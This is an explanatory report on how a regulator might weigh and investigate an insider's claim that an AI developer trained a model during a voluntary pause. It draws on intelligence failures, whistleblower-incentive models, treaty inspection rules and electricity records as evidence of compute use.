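A planted report is one arranged by somebody who gains from the accusation, such as a competitor or a foreign state that wants to slow a rival down. The person who delivers it may be sincere. A competitor could give a worried engineer a convincing document and let the engineer take it to the regulator, so a check on who gains has to include whoever gave the source their evidence, as well as the source.

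The best way to test a document is to compare it with the original on the company's own servers, which is one reason to send the preservation order early. An examiner can also check the metadata, which is information stored with the file, such as when it was created and with what software. An email may also carry a digital signature from the sender's mail system, which lets an examiner check that the message passed through that system and that nobody altered the signed parts. These checks can expose a careless forgery, but a careful forger can edit most metadata. Missing metadata proves very little either way, because messaging apps often strip it from genuine screenshots.

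Checking ordinary facts can expose a forgery. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The press reported that one letter bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. A regulator can check a supposed training approval the same way, by finding out whether the person who signed it held the stated job on that date and whether the company was using that form at the time.

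### Curveball and the danger of a detailed story

An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball" sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and that he had worked on them. A US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reconstructed the case in its March 2005 report.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of his statements between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans wouldn't let American officers question him. The only American who met him before the war was a Defense Department official working with the CIA, who saw him in May 2000 and came away worried that he had a drinking problem. CIA analysts believed him largely because his account was technically detailed and plausible. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq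 had mobile biological-weapons plants, relying almost entirely on him. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the Security Council.

After the invasion, investigators found that Curveball had lost the relevant job in 1995 and had been outside Iraq at some of the times he claimed to have seen events there. The CIA finally questioned him in person in March 2004 and withdrew his reporting as fabricated two months later. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

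He could describe a real site convincingly because he had worked there. In the invented case, the engineer's knowledge of the cluster and its job list deserves the same caution. The nearly 100 reports should count as no more than one source, like the thousands of SEC tips that came from the same two people.

Satellite images showed a wall where Curveball said the trucks drove in and out, but analysts dismissed it as a possible Iraqi deception. The wall should have lowered their confidence in his account, since an open entrance would have raised it. A regulator could make the same mistake if the scheduler's log has no entry for the engineer's job and it assumes the developer deleted the entry. Without some other sign of deletion, such as a gap in the log's numbering, the missing entry should lower the probability that the engineer's claim is true.

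Many people suspected that Iraqi exiles had planted Curveball, because the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had supplied other defectors. The commission concluded that the group had not influenced or controlled him. Likewise, the regulator in the invented case could rule out a plot by a competitor, and the report could still be false.

### A hostile group, right in 2002 and doubtful in 2015

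The National Council of Resistance of Iran is an exile organisation that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, so it has an obvious motive to accuse Iran. It is closely tied to the Mojahedin-e Khalq, which the United States listed as a terrorist organisation until 2012.

On 14 August 2002 the group announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. According to the IAEA's June 2003 report on Iran, ElBaradei asked an Iranian vice-president about both sites in September 2002, after the media reports. When ElBaradei visited Natanz in February 2003, Iran showed him a nearly complete pilot plant for enriching uranium and told him that a far larger one was under construction. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, if enriched further, bombs.

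Journalists and analysts have disputed how the group learned of Natanz. Some think a foreign intelligence service passed it the information, while the group credits its own network inside Iran. Visiting the site showed that the story was right about it, even if a state planted the story, and debating the motive could not have shown that.

In February 2015, while Iran was negotiating over its nuclear programme, the group announced another discovery. It claimed that Iran had used an underground site near Tehran, which it called Lavizan-3, for secret enrichment research since 2008, and it showed a picture of a heavy shielded door. In March, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, argued in *Foreign Policy* that the site belonged to a company making identity documents. He also pointed out that the door picture matched one on the website of an Iranian safe manufacturer. The IAEA has never publicly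 confirmed the claim. Somebody had presented a catalogue photograph as evidence from inside the site, though this doesn't prove that nothing secret was there.

The group had the same motive on both occasions, so a regulator could not have used motive to decide which claim to believe. Its earlier success earned it a hearing in 2015 and would have justified a somewhat higher initial estimate that the new claim was true. But the image of the door still had to be checked separately, and anyone could have done that by searching for it online.

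### When an employer disputes a critic's character

Once a regulator starts asking questions, the developer may call a suspected insider unreliable. A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard that accusation can be to judge. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on or shortly before 1 October 2026. Their concerns were about new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning, and about access for outside reviewers. The published accounts don't report the three claiming that OpenAI trained during its pause.

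OpenAI said the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said there was a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to a report KJZZ carried as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

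The researchers deny sharing confidential information and call the dismissals a pretext. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job", he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

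The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The Information published a story about the design of the Astra model on 1 September, and OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, of the leak and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on the messaging app Signal. Some of those chats used disappearing messages, which Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI gave as one reason for dismissing them. OpenAI said that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice, and Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information.

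Wang's case differs. She said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, so the public can't be sure what the problem was.

Both explanations fit the public sequence of events. A company honestly looking for a leak would have questioned people who talked to outsiders, and so would a company that wanted to get rid of critics. The dismissals therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning they barely favour either explanation. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need the written policy, the date each researcher was first named in the inquiry, and evidence of how OpenAI treated other staff who had used Signal in the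 same way. It would also have to allow for the researchers' interest in presenting their dismissals as punishment and the company's interest in presenting them as discipline.

Even if OpenAI is right on every point, someone who mishandles documents can still report accurately what they saw. A regulator judging an allegation about training should therefore ask the developer for the training records and treat the personnel file as background. The regulator should also avoid asking about one employee's reliability, since the question could identify the source. A developer that volunteers a character assessment before anyone has named a person may be guessing who the source is.

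### Rewards, penalties and standards of proof

The law can change the mix of true and false reports that reach a regulator. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models an employee who knows whether the company has broken the law and decides whether to accuse it. The employee receives a reward, R, if the court convicts the company, and pays a penalty, f, for a false report if the court clears it. The court clears a guilty company with probability n and convicts an innocent one with probability p, both below one half.

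An employee who cares only about the money will accuse a guilty company if

(1 − n) × R > n × f

and will accuse an innocent one if

p × R > (1 − p) × f

A well-designed scheme makes it pay to accuse guilty companies but not innocent ones, so that only guilty companies face accusations. Suppose the reward is $1 million, and courts clear 20% of guilty companies and convict 5% of innocent ones. Any penalty between about $53,000 and $4 million for accusing a company that is then cleared would work. Below that range, accusing any company pays, and above it, even an employee with a true story stays quiet. In this simple version, a penalty equal to the reward always works.

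In the model, if the penalty is too low, employees accuse guilty and innocent companies alike, so an accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the penalty is in the working range, employees make only true accusations and the ratio has no upper limit. A company also has less to lose by breaking the law if being innocent doesn't protect it from accusation.

A stricter standard of proof can narrow the range of penalties that work. Suppose courts in the same example demand so much evidence that they convict only 1% of innocent companies but clear 45% of guilty ones. The range shrinks to between about $10,000 and $1.2 million, so a penalty of $2 million, which worked before, would now keep truthful employees from reporting. Making courts more accurate, so that both kinds of error become rarer, is the only change the authors found helpful without qualification.

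They then add the cost of reprisals, P, which the company can impose whether or not the accusation is true. A reward of f + 2P, where f is the penalty, now has the same effect as a reward of f had before. If reprisals cost the employee $300,000 and the penalty is $200,000, with the original error rates, a reward of $400,000 would exceed the cost of the reprisals, but a truthful employee would still lose $20,000 on average by reporting. With a reward of $800,000, a true report would gain the employee money on average and a false one would lose it. In a further version, the employee gets a separate trial before any penalty, and the balance between reward, penalty and reprisals still matters.

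Buccirossi and colleagues say that false claims don't seem to have been a major problem for several US reward programmes, where informants can face prosecution for perjury. They also cite a study of fraud at large US companies by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in which employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in sectors where rewards were available and 14% elsewhere. Rewards therefore appear to bring in true reports as well as tempting liars. Buccirossi and colleagues also warn against requiring employees to report inside the company first, because guilty managers can then buy their silence. That would matter in the invented case, where the colleague named the head of research.

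The model has limited use for AI pauses. Its employee always knows the truth, so it leaves out honest mistakes, which are probably the main problem here. Penalties can't deter someone who sincerely believes a false story, though fear of them could silence an engineer who is only 60% sure. The accuser in the model also gains nothing unless the court convicts. A competitor or short seller gains from the accusation itself and may not mind losing the case, especially if somebody else signed the report. And an AI developer that breaks a voluntary pause may owe no fine, which would leave no money to pay a reward.

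European Union law deals with mistaken reporters more directly. The 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe, at the time, that their information was true and fell within the directive's scope. They keep that protection if they made an honest mistake, and the preamble makes their motives irrelevant to it. Member states must set penalties for people who knowingly report false information, but each country decides how heavy those penalties are. The directive doesn't require rewards.

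The engineer in the invented case would probably meet the test on truth. They saw a 16,384-chip job during a pause and heard from a colleague that it was pretraining, which gave them reasonable grounds to believe it was, even if the job turns out to be reinforcement learning. The test on scope is harder to meet, because the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, which don't include breaking a voluntary pause. The engineer would need reasonable grounds to think that the developer had also broken some other duty.

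A regulator can use the same distinction at the first interview by telling every source that a knowingly false statement may bring a penalty, where the law provides one, and that an honest mistake will not. To keep to this, it should record a report it couldn't confirm as unconfirmed, and use the word "false" only where it can show that the source knew the report was untrue.

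## Deciding how far to investigate, and what false alarms cost

The engineer's report is probably wrong, with a 17% chance of being true. But if a regulator dismissed every report with that probability, about one in six of them would be true. The regulator has to decide how much money and disruption a 17% chance justifies, knowing that much of both will fall on a developer that has probably kept its word.

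### What a false alarm costs

Staff time is the easiest cost to count, but it can grow without limit because investigators who find nothing at one site can always search another. In October 2003, US newspapers reported that the government had spent at least $300 million looking for banned weapons in Iraq and wanted $600 million more. The search found no stockpiles. Few inspection bodies publish what a false alarm costs them, so the other cost figures in this section are invented. In the example, checking outside records costs $200,000, enough to pay a small team of accountants and engineers for a few weeks.

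Interrupting work can cost more than paying the inspectors. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving the 16,384 chips idle costs about $790,000 a day. Inspectors can read most logs while the chips keep running, so this cost arises mainly if they freeze the machines to preserve evidence.

Inspectors may also expose trade secrets. The launch settings that would show whether a job was pretraining also show how large the model is and how the developer trains it, which competitors would want to know. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and costs to industry among the downsides of their proposed treaty, but they don't quantify either.

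If news of an investigation gets out, the developer's share price may fall even if it did nothing wrong. Once the price recovers, most of the loss will have been a transfer from investors who sold during the dip to those who bought. But the company itself loses if it raises money while the price is down. For example, selling $10 billion of new shares at 5% below their real value would give the buyers about $530 million. That is over 2,500 times the price of the records check, so keeping the early steps quiet saves far more than spending less on staff.

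A team investigating a false report also can't investigate other reports. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the UN body that inspected Iraq before the 2003 war. He told the Security Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors (Blix 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*).

### What it costs to ignore a true report

For example, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business before it collapsed in December 2008, according to a 2009 report by the SEC's inspector general. Its staff looked into him several times without uncovering the fraud, and investors lost more than $17 billion of the money they had paid in. The inspector general concluded that a simple inquiry to one of several outside parties would have shown that Madoff wasn't trading in the volumes he claimed. The SEC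 put plenty of effort into the tips but relied too much on what Madoff told it.

If the engineer is right and the regulator does nothing, the developer finishes the run and keeps the weights after the pause ends. Other paused developers may conclude that nobody checks. The engineer may go to a newspaper, and the coverage would prompt the developer to start removing evidence from its records. Colleagues who see the regulator ignore the report are less likely to come forward themselves.

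### The threshold rule and the ladder of steps

A simple rule sets these costs against each other. A step is worth taking when

probability of a violation × value of exposing it > cost of the step

For the engineer's report, the probability of a violation is 4/23 and the records check costs $200,000. The check is justified if exposing a violation is worth more than $200,000 × 23/4, or $1.15 million. Dividing the cost of a step by the value of exposing a violation gives the lowest probability that justifies the step.

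The value of exposing a violation includes the harm avoided by stopping the run early and the effect on other developers. This value can't be looked up, so the table uses two invented figures, $20 million and $200 million. The table includes both the developer's and the regulator's costs.

| Step | Who notices | Invented cost | Probability needed at $20 million | Probability needed at $200 million |
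|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records from the cloud provider and power supplier | Only the suppliers, if they keep the request to themselves | $200,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| The developer's own logs and launch settings | The developer | $1 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| Site inspection | The developer, its staff and probably the press | $5 million | 25% | 2.5% |
| Order switching off the one hall for ten days | Everyone | $10 million | 50% | 5% |
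| Order switching off all 200,000 chips for ten days | Everyone | $100 million | Never justified | 50% |

At 17% and the lower value, the regulator can justify asking the suppliers and the developer for records, but not a site inspection. At the higher value, the inspection and the one-hall order are also justified at once. People who disagree about whether to inspect may therefore disagree about how bad the violation would be, and it would help to check this before arguing about the engineer.

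Applying the rule to each step separately undervalues the cheap steps, because their results can save the regulator from an expensive mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a records check is positive for 90% of true allegations and 30% of false ones. A positive result would raise the probability that the allegation is true from 17% to 39%, enough to justify an inspection even at the lower value of $20 million. A negative result would cut it to 3%, too low to justify even asking the developer for its logs. Inspecting immediately would lose about $1.5 million on average, since the inspection costs $5 million and 17% of $20 million is $3.5 million. Checking the records first, and inspecting only after a positive result, would gain about $900,000 on average, even if the records check never exposed a violation by itself.

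The halt orders in the table switch off the chips, whatever they are running. A regulator with the legal power could instead order the developer not to pretrain, which would barely affect an innocent developer because it has already stopped. The order wouldn't reveal a secret run, but it would turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty with a penalty. The regulator could justify it even if a secret run were unlikely.

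The developer may also refuse a request, which is evidence too. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, Blix says inspectors are unlikely to catch anybody red-handed, because a country with something to hide would rather deny access. He calls the refusal "smoke" rather than a smoking gun. Companies also have innocent reasons to refuse, especially when the request covers their launch settings, so a regulator should offer them a way to show the records under tight confidentiality before reading much into a refusal.

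### How often inspectors in Iraq found anything

Iraq is a rare case in which governments named particular sites and independent inspectors then went to look. UN inspectors returned on 27 November 2002, after four years without inspections, and left shortly before the invasion in March 2003. An article published by the IAEA quotes Blix as counting about 700 inspections, none of which found weapons of mass destruction.

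Most of those visits didn't start from a tip. Britain and the United States also gave the inspectors lists of suspect sites, and Blix expected a lot from these lists. He reasoned that governments so sure of the weapons ought to know something about where they were, according to the record of his evidence to Britain's official inquiry into the war, *2010 07 27 Transcript Blix S2* (2010). The inspectors checked around three dozen of these sites, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*. Blix told Arms Control Today that only three visits prompted by intelligence found anything. They turned up a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads.

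Three finds at about 36 sites is a rate of roughly 8%, but none was an actual weapon of mass destruction, which is what the governments had alleged. If each tip had had a 10% chance of being right, the chance of 36 visits in a row without finding any such weapons would have been only about 2%. That calculation assumes that the tips were independent, but many came from defectors, and one bad source could have spoiled several tips, as Curveball showed. The figure of 36 is also rough. The Iraq Inquiry reported that British leads covered 19 sites, of which the inspectors visited seven, partly examined one and scanned another with ground-penetrating radar. More than half of the British sites therefore went untested before the war.

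The empty visits changed Blix's view. He told the Iraq Inquiry that in February 2003 he warned Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that he had less faith in the intelligence than before, although he still thought Iraq had prohibited items. Blair replied that the intelligence was clear, according to a record of the conversation quoted by the inquiry. A regulator could avoid this kind of disagreement by tracking how often each source's tips prove correct. After a dozen empty checks, the next tip from the same source should start with a lower probability than the first.

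An inspection can also find a violation other than the one reported. Blix described the finds as evidence of "more or less grey things". Iraq had broken rules about imports and declarations, but the documents contained nothing new. In the invented case, the developer promised to stop even small pretraining runs. An inspection might find a forgotten test on 64 chips, which would be a real breach but not the run that the engineer reported. The regulator should record the two separately so that an inaccurate tip isn't mistaken for an accurate one.

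### What the rule leaves out

A step can miss a real violation. British defence intelligence believed that mistakes had led at least two UN inspections in Iraq to miss concealed material, according to the Iraq Inquiry. If the records check would reveal only half of real violations, the value of exposing one has to double, to $2.3 million, for the check to be worth its cost.

The rule also gives no credit for clearing an innocent developer. Blix argued in 2004, in remarks that the Carnegie Endowment (2004) published, that more inspections would have covered every site the intelligence agencies suspected and found no weapons, making the war harder to launch. He had an interest in defending his inspectors' work, and the empty visits before the war hadn't stopped it. Still, he was right that a negative result has a value. Adding it gives

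probability of a violation × value of exposing it + probability of no violation × value of clearing the developer > cost of the step

With a 19/23 chance that the engineer is wrong, the $200,000 check pays for itself if clearing the developer is worth about $242,000, even if exposing a violation were worth nothing. For a company about to sell shares, a believable clearance could easily be worth that much. A quick look at documents the developer picked wouldn't provide one.

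The threshold also stops working as a filter when the stakes are very high. If a forbidden run might lead to a catastrophe, a regulator could sincerely value exposing it at $1 trillion. The $5 million inspection would then be justified at a probability of only 1 in 200,000, and almost any anonymous note would meet that. Planting a report is easy, so a competitor could keep inspectors in a rival's buildings all year. A regulator that believes the stakes are this high needs a fixed budget, which it should spend first on the reports where a dollar of checking is likely to expose the most.

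The person applying the rule may also overlook losses that fall on others. A regulator that looks only at its own budget would pay little more to have 200,000 chips switched off than to send a lawyer's letter, because the developer pays for the rest. A regulator that mainly fears a lawsuit may make the opposite mistake and ignore the public's loss from a missed violation.

### Why some inspections should happen without a tip

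The regulator's policy also affects whether anyone comes forward, which the analysis so far has ignored. *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2013) models this with three players. In the invented case, they would be the regulator, a manager at the developer and an informant such as the engineer.

The regulator moves first, committing to inspect with probability q₁ if the informant reports cheating and q₀ if the informant reports nothing. The manager then decides whether to cheat, and threatens to punish the informant by an amount r if an inspection comes. The informant sees whether the manager cheats and decides whether to report it. The manager sees whether inspectors arrive but never sees the report.

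An informant who knows of cheating will report it if

q₁ × (a − r) ≥ q₀ × (b − r)

Here a is what the informant gains from an inspection after reporting, and b is the gain from an inspection after keeping quiet. Punishment follows any inspection, so a silent informant also suffers if inspectors happen to come. Rearranged, the formula shows that the manager can silence the informant with any threat above

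(q₁ × a − q₀ × b) ÷ (q₁ − q₀)

If the regulator inspects only after tips, q₀ is zero and the formula reduces to a. Because q₁ drops out, promising to inspect more often after a tip does nothing to encourage the informant. If the informant stays silent, there is no inspection, so the manager never has to carry out the threat.

If the regulator sometimes inspects without a tip, a manager who has threatened to punish an insider for informing must carry out the threat after those inspections too, or it loses credibility. Each punishment may lose the manager a good engineer or lead to a lawsuit, so routine inspections make threats a riskier way to keep insiders quiet.

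The table shows the manager's average result under three policies, calculated with the payoffs that Chassang and Padró i Miquel use for a diagram. The informant's a is 3 and b is 1. The manager gains 3 by cheating, loses 10 from an inspection if guilty or 4 if innocent, and loses 5 for each unit of punishment.

| Inspections without a report | Inspections after a report | Threat that silences the informant | Manager's result from cheating | Manager's result from honesty | What the manager does |
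|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3 | +3.00 | 0 | Cheats |
| 12% | 100% | 3.3 | −0.16 | −0.48 | Cheats |
| 12% | 36% | 4 | −0.60 | −0.48 | Stays honest |

Inspecting after every report fails twice here, although it sounds like the toughest policy. In the second row, an inspection is still a strong sign that somebody talked, so a fairly small threat keeps the informant quiet. In the third row, the regulator leaves almost two-thirds of reports uninspected. An inspection then reveals less about the informant, so the manager needs a bigger threat and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

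With the same payoffs, the regulator could achieve the same result by inspecting after every report and raising the routine inspection rate from 12% to 14%. Skipping some reports saves money because the regulator inspects fewer honest companies. That saving matters to a tax office with a million firms, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. An AI regulator would do better to inspect them all regularly than to explain to the public why it ignored a credible report that turned out to be true.

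Unlike the engineer, the model's informant knows for certain whether the manager is cheating. Some informants also want to hurt an honest company. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), a later version of the paper, calls them "malicious" and warns that measures to protect whistleblowers may empower them. When some informants are malicious, you can't infer the amount of cheating from the number of complaints under any one policy. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest raising the probability of routine inspections until people start to complain, then raising the probabilities of inspection with and without a complaint in the same proportion and watching how complaints change. If the share of companies with a complaint fell from 30% to 18%, at least 12% of the companies must have been cheating at the start. This method needs many companies, so it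 wouldn't work for frontier AI.

Their real-world example is British accounting. Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked the accounts of listed companies, investigated only after a complaint. It then began to examine a significant number of companies each year without waiting for complaints. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that a company's own auditor is the natural informant. Under the old system, a company under investigation knew that its auditor had probably complained. Routine checks protected the auditor because an investigation could now begin without a complaint.

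They rightly call this "merely a suggestive anecdote". Accounting standards were changing across Europe during the same years, and new rules could produce more errors or more disputes about what counted as an error. The numbers also don't show how many of the 50 complaints were justified.

The same logic gives a second reason to begin with quiet steps. The manager in the model reacts to an inspection that everyone can see. If the cloud provider hands over its records without telling its customer, the manager has nothing to react to. For open steps, the regulator could check every paused developer, so that an inspection wouldn't single out the one that was reported. In the invented case, checking one developer's logs costs $1 million and checking five would cost $5 million, so protecting the engineer this way adds $4 million. With a 17% chance of exposing a violation, checking all five is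 worthwhile only if exposing one is worth more than about $29 million. Routine checks that began before any report arrived would protect the engineer in the same way, and they might also find violations.

### Rules against abusive requests

States faced a similar problem when they drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. It lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Without some restraint, a hostile government could use that right to look around a rival's factories.

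Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Inspectors normally have at most 84 hours on site, and the host may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Afterwards the Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost.

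No government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, and nobody has tested the penalty for abuse. The rules may have deterred frivolous requests, but they are unlikely to have deterred serious ones. Governments may have feared a request in return, or worried that naming a site would reveal how they knew about it, a risk that informants also face on a smaller scale.

Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections in their 2025 draft treaty on the Convention's but reversed the default, so an inspection goes ahead only with credible information and the consensus of an Executive Council. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. Once the Council agrees, the host has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving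 it. Both the accused and the accusing state must approve the inspectors, who may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The draft's articles on inspections and disputes set no penalty for an abusive request. The veto and the cap limit abuse instead, but both would also protect a cheat. A country hiding one data centre would benefit from planting weak tips about harmless buildings, because each resulting inspection would use up one of the 20 allowed. The draft provides for continuous monitoring of declared data centres, so inspectors there would need no tip. At an undeclared site, their arrival would suggest that someone had talked, although a government could claim that it had spotted the site by satellite.

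A regulator dealing with one company could apply the Convention's penalty to that company's competitors. It could require a rival to sign its complaint and to pay for the investigation if the regulator later proves the complaint was abusive. It shouldn't ask the same of the engineer, who, unlike a government or a rival company, can't afford a $5 million inspection and would stay quiet.

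## Checking power records

Asking the power supplier for its records is part of the regulator's cheapest step, and the regulator can do it without telling the developer. A run on 16,384 chips would use electricity that someone has to supply and bill, so it would leave a trace outside the developer's own systems, with a company that has little reason to protect the developer. How much that trace reveals depends on how often the power use was recorded.

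### How much power the job would need

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is an amount, equal to one megawatt drawn for a thousand hours. In the invented case, the engineer's 16,384 chips would fill 2,048 servers of eight chips each. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for its DGX H100, a widely used eight-chip server. Suppose the hall contains servers with that rating, running at 80% of it, and that cooling and electrical losses add a fifth:

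2,048 servers × 10.2 kW × 0.8 × 1.2 ≈ 20 MW

Over 40 days, or 960 hours, the hall would use about 19 GWh.

The 80% is slightly high. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark results and found that even demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of the rating. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) found that a server peaked at about 8.4 kW, or 82% of the rating, with its chips almost fully busy. The fifth added for overhead is also at the upper end of the range in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that a building uses 1.1 to 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment. Using 76% and adding a tenth for overhead lowers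 the answer to about 17 MW.

A regulator that multiplied the number of servers by their full rated power would expect 25 MW, and might mistake an accurately reported 20 MW for a shortfall. Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates based on rated power were off by 27% to 37% on average, compared with about 11% for a model they fitted to measured power.

The regulator also has to know which chips the hall contains. One rack of NVIDIA's recent Vera Rubin system, which has 72 chips, needs 190 to 230 kW (Mughees et al.). The same number of these chips, 16,384, would need 43 to 52 MW before cooling.

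### Why a low reading settles more than a high one

If the hall's meter registered a steady 2 MW throughout the 40 days, the engineer's claim about that hall would be false. Idle chips still use 20% to 25% of full power, according to Mughees and colleagues, so 2,048 idle servers would draw 4 or 5 MW. At 2 MW, most of the servers must have been off. Even if all the power went to busy servers, it could run only about 200 of them, a tenth of the number the engineer described.

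Three checks come before that conclusion. The first is whether the meter covers every source of electricity, because some data centres generate their own. In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, data centres quickly moved about 1.5 gigawatts of demand to their own backup systems. Demand on the grid fell, although the buildings still needed the power. Operators wouldn't normally run a hall on backup generators for 40 days, but a site with permanent gas turbines could power one for that long, and the regulator would then need the fuel bills as well.

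The figure must also be a steady reading, not an average. An average of 2 MW over 40 days is 1.9 GWh, which is also what the hall would use if it ran at 20 MW for four days and was switched off the rest of the time. An average that low would disprove "40 days, day and night", which the engineer mostly heard from the colleague, but it would not rule out a shorter breach. The hall may also be the wrong one, since only the colleague identified it, so if the reading is low, the regulator should check the provider's other halls before closing the file.

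A reading of 20 MW proves much less. Mughees and colleagues describe training and inference as having comparable power needs. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which, at peak, training clusters came within about 3% of their power limit, while inference clusters left about 21% unused. So a hall running near its limit is a little more likely to be training. But 20 MW is well below the servers' nominal maximum of 25 MW, and a hall full of servers answering requests could draw that much.

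The likelihood ratio of a match is therefore not far above 1, so a match can't establish the allegation. The hall would also have been busy if the engineer had mistaken a permitted job for pretraining. A match is mainly evidence against the possibility that the engineer made up the job. A 2 MW reading would be close to impossible if the engineer were right, so its ratio is close to zero. That reading would be almost enough on its own to refute the allegation.

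### Which records exist for past dates

The table lists the records from slowest to fastest. The retention periods are rough because they differ between companies and countries, so the regulator's first letter to each holder should ask how long it keeps its records.

| Record | How often | Who holds it | How long it tends to last | What it could show about the engineer's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
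| Monthly bill | One total a month | The power supplier; the cloud provider or the building's owner | Years, as an accounting record | Whether the site used enough electricity for the job |
| Interval data | Every 15 minutes in many markets | The power supplier or the company that runs the meter | Often a year or more | When the load started and stopped; whether it fell at night |
| Rack power strips | Depends on the monitoring software | The cloud provider or the building's owner | As long as the operator chose | How many servers were busy at once |
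| Grid telemetry | Every second to every few seconds | The grid operator or transmission company | Varies; old readings may survive only as averages | Sudden starts and stops at the substation |
| Fast meter | At least twice a second | Whoever installed it | Usually nothing from before installation | The pulse of synchronised training |
| Probe on one chip's supply cable | Thousands to millions of times a second | The inspectors | Nothing from before installation | Whether that chip was training |

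A monthly bill is the easiest power record to obtain, but also the easiest to misread. If the job started halfway through a 30-day month, the hall would use about 9 GWh, from 15 days at 20 MW and 15 days with the servers idling. A steady 12 MW all month would give the same total. The bill may also cover a whole campus. On a site with ten such halls, one hall accounts for a tenth of the total, and ordinary changes in the other nine could hide a change in that one.

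Interval data is the most useful record a regulator is likely to get. Forty days of quarter-hourly readings give 3,840 data points, enough to date the start and end of the job and compare them with the pause. Inference for customers rises and falls with the day and the week, as Mughees and colleagues point out, while a long training run draws nearly constant power from hour to hour. A flat line for 40 days would support the engineer's claim, but permitted work could also produce one if the developer ran reinforcement learning or a large batch of evaluations around the clock. A line that dropped every night would contradict the colleague's claim that the job ran "day and night".

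The power strips in the racks often have meters. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* for clusters of these servers recommend strips with remote monitoring and no more than four servers to a rack, which would put the 2,048 servers in at least 512 racks. If all the racks went from idle to full power within the same minute, the likely explanation is one large job. If they did so at scattered times over a week, the engineer probably saw many small jobs under one name. These readings may be unavailable, though. Vercellino and colleagues note that companies leasing space to many customers often can't see power use at the level of a rack or server, and that the largest cloud companies treat how much power their facilities use as a business secret.

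Grid operators monitor substations continuously through a telemetry system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, explain why these readings rarely lead anyone to notice a training run. Each alarm covers one substation, so an operator watching three data centres sees three unrelated changes even if one job is driving all three. The paper proposes an index of how closely the sites' loads move together, which for three sites runs from one-third (no connection) to 1 (perfect step), and tests it on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. The index could help detect a run spread over several campuses, but the job the engineer reported was in a single hall.

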